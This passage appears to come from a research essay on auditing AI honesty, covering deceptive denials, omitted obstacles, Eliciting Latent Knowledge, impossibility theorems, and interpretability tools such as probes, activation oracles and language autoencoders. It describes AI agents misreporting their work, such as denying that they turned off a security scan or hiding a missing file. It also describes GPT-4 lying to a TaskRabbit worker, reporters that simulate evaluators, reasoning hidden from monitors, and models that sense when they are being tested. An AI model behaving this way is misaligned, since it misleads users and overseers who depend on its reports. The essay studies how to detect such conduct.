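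A prompt can also change what the model believes. The same researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. It gave up the claim more easily when they told it only to pretend to be Qwen. Comparing its answers with and without the first prompt would suggest that Gemini was lying, though it may have been sincere both times. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when told it could stop roleplaying.

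Ren and colleagues anticipated both problems and avoided obviously fictional settings and prompts that announced new evidence. But in one of their six categories, the prompt supplies the facts that the model is supposed to know. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this category therefore has no questions to elicit the model's belief. Leaving them out assumes that the model believes what the prompt tells it. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up prompted claims when challenged, so it may be more accurate to say that the model supposes what the prompt tells it.

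This category is closest to the auditor's case, because a coding agent also learns about the failed tests from text in its context. A fresh copy of the model hasn't read the log, so she can't ask it what it believes about the run. But she can copy the agent just after it reads the log and ask several copies neutral questions about the outcome while the original writes its report. Her questions should identify the run by server and time, so that "the tests" refers to the same thing in the copies' answers as in the original's report.

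### False denials and omitted obstacles

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had pretended to be visually impaired to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Ren and colleagues cite this as an example of deceptive behaviour. It fits their definition well because the worker was a real person, not a character in a story, and the false statement was useful only if he believed it.

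A false denial can be harder to classify. Suppose an agent turns off a slow security scan so that it can finish a job on time. When the user asks whether it changed any settings, it answers "no". There are at least four explanations:

- The command that turned off the scan is no longer in the agent's context, so the denial is an honest mistake.
- The agent takes "settings" to mean those of the program it was repairing, so it has answered a different question.
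- The agent produces reassuring answers to questions of this kind without checking them.
- The agent registers that it turned off the scan and is trying to hide it.

The auditor can check whether the command is still in the context, and can ask again about the scan by name. She can distinguish the last two explanations by varying what the user already knows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden with a poker player who bluffs because of what her opponent will think. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Likewise, an agent that still denies turning off the scan right after the user quotes the command probably isn't adjusting its answer to what the user believes. If the denial disappears whenever the user can see the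 command, concealment becomes more likely.

Omissions fall outside most of these definitions. An agent might be asked to update a customer database from three files, find that one is missing, and write, "I updated the database from the files provided." The sentence is true, so it satisfies a norm of truthfulness. Friedl and colleagues define honesty only for answers to questions, and nobody asked about missing files. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave omissions out of MASK. Yet the user will probably think that the database is complete. The agent clearly falls short only under a standard like that of the 2026 audit of coding sessions, which considers what a reasonable user would believe after reading the report.

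The auditor can copy the agent at the point where it wrote the report and ask the copy whether any file was missing. If the copy answers yes, the information was available to the agent and it left it out, which is enough to call the report inadequate. This doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone, because it may have learned in training that short, cheerful reports do well.

### When training changes how a model uses a word

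Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may show what they intended. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that an explicit plan to deceive is usually unambiguous, but warns that future models might deceive without writing anything down, or might encode their reasoning so that a monitor can't read it. Readers could also misunderstand the reasoning if training had changed how the model used an ordinary word.

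Suppose developers reward an agent for finished programs, using grading software that penalises some warnings and ignores others. Before stopping, the agent often writes in its reasoning that the program is "clean". In this invented example, researchers examine 180 runs.

| Warnings in the program | Runs with "clean" in the reasoning (of 60) |
|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| Only warnings that the grader ignores | 54 |
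| Some that the grader penalises | 3 |

The agent uses or withholds the word "clean" correctly in 57 + 6 + 57 = 120 runs (67%) if it means "without warnings", and in 57 + 54 + 57 = 168 runs (93%) if it means "without warnings that the grader penalises".

The better fit doesn't prove that the meaning has changed. Burge's patient also misapplied "arthritis", and his word kept its public meaning because he deferred to other speakers. If the agent's word works the same way, "clean" still means "without warnings", and the agent's reasoning is false in 57 of these runs. Millikan's theory supports the opposite conclusion, because it holds that a word's meaning depends on why its use persists. "Clean" persisted in the agent's reasoning because it led the agent to stop when the grader would pass its work. Koch's argument that models are designed to preserve reference gives little support to the public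 meaning here, because this stage of training rewards finished programs rather than using words as people do.

The case for a new meaning is stronger in the agent's reasoning than in its report, because the main user of the word in the reasoning is the agent itself at a later step, while the report is for someone else. As with "boot" in Toronto, a word in the report can't have a meaning that its readers have no reason to expect. So "the program is clean" in a report to a user means that the program has no warnings, even if the agent used "clean" differently while working. The same sentence could therefore be true in the reasoning and false in the report.

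To judge whether the report was also dishonest, the auditor can ask a copy of the agent whether the program has any warnings. If the copy says there are two, the agent had the information in terms the user would have understood, so its private use of "clean" is a poor excuse. If the copy says there are none, she has to ask about a particular warning by name, because the agent may have changed its use of "warning" as well.

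## Getting a model to report what it knows

When the auditor asks a copy of the agent whether its program has warnings, she relies on the copy to answer from what the agent has registered. But training may have taught the copy to give whatever answer a reviewer would accept. She can catch this if she can check the answer herself, but often she can't. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases.

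### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system operates the vault's many devices to protect a diamond, and people can see inside only through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video will get a high rating.

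A series of actions too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video would look perfect, so the system might choose those actions. But to predict that video, the predictor must have worked out what would happen to the camera, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond will be gone.

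Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on simple cases, in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. They might get either of two reporters. If *z* is the predictor's internal state and *v* is the actions and the whole video, including the predicted part, then

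direct translator: answer = *f*(*z*)

human simulator: answer = *g*(*v*)

Here *f* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use, and *g* computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. When the thief uses the screen, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A very good human simulator would imitate the careful reader in the test-log example.

In the training cases people understood what was happening, so *f*(*z*) and *g*(*v*) both equal the label every time. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and the loss gives no basis for choosing the translator. If misleading videos caused people to mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the translator would match 990 labels and the simulator all 1,000, so training would favour the simulator.

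### Better labels and penalties

One response is to find cases that the human simulator would label incorrectly. For instance, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool an observer, and then label the case. If she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the observer may not think of that one. Such cases rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

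AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, so people could still know less than the predictor. People could also adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, and they could then label only the video.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising features that only the simulator should have. A translator needs a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning does not. A subtler option is to penalise reporters that depend on the end of the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place, whereas a simulator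 needs the finished video. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by answering "yes" as soon as the calculation shows either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If a competent thief disables the camera first, the reporter can determine what people will believe before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

These failures occur in imagined worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it fails, so their counterexamples do not show how often it would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

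### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument about labels as theorems. Let *o* be what the agent observes, Y the fact in question, D the agent's answer and E the verdict of the evaluator, human or otherwise. The agent gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy in every situation under consideration. It is an evaluation simulator if it answers with the evaluator's expected verdict.

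Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose that in some training situation σ

argmax*ᵧ* P*σ*(E = *y* | *o*) ≠ argmax*ᵧ* P*σ*(Y = *y* | *o*)

so that the most probable verdict differs from the most probable fact. Then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest. The reason is that an answer *y* earns an expected reward of P(E = *y* | *o*). For example, an agent that has read a full test log might give failure a probability of 90%, but expect an evaluator who sees only a summary to conclude "passed" with a probability of 80%. "Passed" then earns 0.8 on average and "failed" only 0.2. The proof also needs the agent's own best guess to be "failed". For this, Friedl and colleagues use a result by Richens and Everitt that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a nearly accurate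 causal model of its environment. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations S but makes some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce an evaluation simulator. To see why, compare two goals:

U₁ = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise

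U₂ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

In every situation in S, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues U₂ everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy does not rule it out. Outside S, the agent's answers match the evaluator's mistakes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. The theorem does not show that the bad outcome is likely, and it relies mainly on the premise of indifference. Actual training favours some networks over others that give the same answers. In 2023, for example, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. Developers could also examine the agent's internal states, not just its answers. The theorem is most useful for identifying indifference as the premise that a solution has to make false.

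Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get better results from flawed feedback by telling the model about the flaws. Their model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, they gave the model prompts describing an evaluator with no suggestibility, which it had not seen before. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. But the method worked in only six of nine runs.

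In effect, Harris and colleagues let the model simulate its evaluator and then tell it that the evaluator is very good. A model that simulates an infallible evaluator would give the same answers as a translator. For this to work in the vault example, the prompt would have to describe someone who always knows whether the diamond is there, and the model would have to take "the diamond" to refer to the stone rather than to what the camera shows.

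### When the model has different variables

Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming shared variables and unambiguous questions, as they do when they define honesty. They acknowledge that ELK may be hard even to define without these assumptions.

Ontology identification is the task of finding the parts of a model's internal picture that correspond to the things people's words refer to. It is needed when the model and people don't share variables. Christiano and colleagues give a simple case in which people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the three places contains it. A predictor might also model the world in terms of atoms, or in terms of social forces without representing individual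 people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the predictor's variables as concepts at all.

Mismatches also affect the definition of an honest answer as the agent's best guess about Y. If the agent has no variable Y, this has to mean its best guess about *f*(Z), where Z stands for the variables it does have and *f* is a translation. Suppose the predictor assigns a 2% probability to a crystal of carbon being on the pedestal and 99% to the camera showing one. Answering "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there is a lie if *f* translates "the diamond is there" as the crystal being on the pedestal, but honest if *f* translates it as the camera showing one. So nobody can say whether the answer is honest without first saying which translation is correct.

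### Convenient interpretations

An argument from logic shows that it would not be enough to guarantee that the reporter is a translator, meaning that it assigns each English word to some part of the predictor and reads its answers off those parts. Training rewards the reporter for agreeing with a teacher, so it favours any assignment that makes the teacher's answers true. There are usually many such assignments, as in the example of the three test runs. If the teacher has made mistakes, training could favour an unintended assignment that makes all her answers true over the intended one, which makes some of them false.

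The reporter could even choose a new assignment for every question. If the predictor has one active part and one inactive part, the reporter can make "the diamond is in the room" true by assigning the sentence to the active part, or false by assigning it to the inactive part. In principle, this also works for longer lists of sentences, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would say and then build an interpretation that makes it true. It would technically be a translator but would answer exactly like a human simulator.

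Developers can make this harder by requiring the same assignment for every question and penalising complicated assignments. Asking more questions also helps, because two different things in the world rarely match in every respect. But these measures are weakest against a simple, natural alternative that fits the teacher's answers very well, such as what the camera shows.

### Tracing where a term came from

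One proposed remedy is to train the reporter to match researchers' account of what each part of the predictor does, instead of training it on questions about the vault. The researchers would develop this account by examining the predictor's internals, starting while it was still in training. They would note when each new internal term appeared and use its history to interpret it later. For instance, if they knew that the next batch of data would teach the network to recognise cats, they could watch for a part that began to respond to cats.

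This is an externalist proposal. It interprets an internal term much as Kripke interprets a name, by tracing how the term was introduced and what has happened to it since. Examining the finished weights can't recover this history, since two models with the same weights may have different histories. Developers who save copies of a network during training already have part of the record.

However, the history may be as ambiguous as the finished network. Whenever the predictor saw a diamond during training, it also saw an image of one, so both were present when the term appeared. This is the same problem Ostertag raises about water and oxygen. Training also rewarded the predictor only for getting the video right, which gives a sceptic some reason to say that its states are about images. The best reply is that keeping track of the diamond was useful because the diamond explains the images, which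 is the argument Coelho Mollo and Millière make about text. Developers could strengthen that reply by including cases in which the diamond or its image is present without the other, such as a diamond behind a screen that later falls over.

A term's function may also change after the term first appears, so labeling it once, early on, would not be enough. If the researchers make systematic mistakes, the reporter will learn those too. It could then end up simulating interpretability researchers, which would be an improvement only to the extent that they understand the network.

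### What "diamond" should mean

Suppose the owner of a diamond pictures a clear, glittering stone on a pedestal. A thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy, and she asks, "Is the diamond still there?" The answer is no, even though the scene still matches her picture. She is asking about the thing her word refers to, which is what she got a security system to protect.

If the thief leaves another real diamond of the same size, the scene matches her picture even better, but the diamond on the pedestal isn't the one she asked about. A translator that checked only what kind of material was at each point would wrongly answer "yes". To answer correctly, it would have to identify the stone she put in the vault and follow it through time.

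Christiano and colleagues are also concerned with the referent, since the clearest failures they describe involve questions about something "out there" in the world. But they suggest that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what its terms mean. Those answers can be wrong. Putnam's speakers of 1750 would have called XYZ "water" and, on his view, been mistaken. The test is better if people are told all the relevant facts before they answer. For example, an owner who is told that the stone is glass will say that her diamond is gone.

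A correct answer can still leave out something the asker would care about. Until the nineteenth century, nobody knew that "jade" covers two different minerals. Suppose someone in 1763 asked whether her jade was still in the vault, after a chemical process had turned it from one mineral into the other. "Yes" would arguably have been true, but she might have cared about the difference if she had known of it. It seems best to answer about the referent and then mention any fact that would surprise someone who understands the situation as the asker does. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside, which is reasonable as long as models still fail on clear ones.

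### Models that are wrong on cue

To test whether a method recovers knowledge that a model is not reporting, researchers need a model they know has that knowledge. In work first published in 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on the models' activations for prompts mentioning Alice and tested them on prompts mentioning Bob.

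The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. So the models still contained information about the right answer when they gave a wrong one, and a probe trained on easy questions could often find it.

This method assumes that a state which marks correct answers in one context has the same content in the other, and that "correct" is the right label for that content. Alice was always correct, so the state could instead be about what Alice would say. To tell which it is, researchers would need a context in which Alice makes mistakes.

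### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe can detect only the property that its training labels mark. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer any question in English about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the oracle's processing at marked places in a prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle was trained on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

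Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. In another test, where a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%.

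These tests address a worry close to the human simulator problem, that an oracle might reconstruct the text the other model was reading and then answer as any reader would. Reconstructing the text would not have been enough here, because the secret words were not in it. In a similar test, the researchers trained models on facts about invented people and gave them only a person's name. The oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The fine-tuned models could state over 80% of the facts when asked openly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models had learned. The oracles also often guessed wrongly without any sign of doubt.

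An oracle's training assumes that the researchers' labels, which describe texts, also describe the content of internal states. It also relies on the oracle and its target model sharing concepts. This is plausible because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, the two are usually the same network apart from two small sets of added weights. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on the activations of secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

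### Descriptions that rebuild a state

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of the need for labels. One copy of the model turns an activation vector *h* into a few lines of English, and another turns the English back into a vector *ĥ*. After a first stage in which both learn from summaries of texts, training rewards them for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The usual score is

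1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average vector. Always guessing *h̄* would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, deny this method's assumption that a description good enough to rebuild a state also gives its content. A description can identify something without being true of it, as "the man who discovered those axioms" can identify Peano even though he didn't discover them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the text's general theme rather than its details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

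The researchers therefore checked their main findings in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description of its state to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into model states, and added the difference to the model's actual state. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another case, early versions of the model answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They were using the model's training history to help interpret its state, which is the externalist remedy.

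The hardest case is whether a model believes it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state about how artificial the prompt looks would change in the same way. Their caution is supported by the 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions in which the descriptions suggested awareness of a test, since both were conversations about designing evaluations. A state about the topic of evaluation would explain those two cases just as well as a belief about being tested would.

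In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more directly whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that the model cannot report. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, phrasing the questions in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore revealed latent knowledge, though the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 answered far more accurately from the text alone.

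They also found that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but those for the book's period and for reasoning about mathematics problems later fell while reconstruction kept improving. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument, because a description can get better at identifying a state while leaving out what an auditor wants to know.

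Comparing two models can make a hidden difference easier to find. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference in activations between a model that keeps a word secret and the original model, and recovers the word for most of the models tested. The method does worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that fine-tuning has made broadly misaligned.

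In the test most relevant to the auditor, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the runs in which Qwen invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". That is a good reason to look for the missing records, but the phrase could reflect either a belief that the records are invented or only how artificial the task seemed. The auditor could run the task again with a working tool and equally artificial records. If the word "mock" still appeared in the descriptions, it would be poor evidence that Qwen had known it was making up the records in the original runs.
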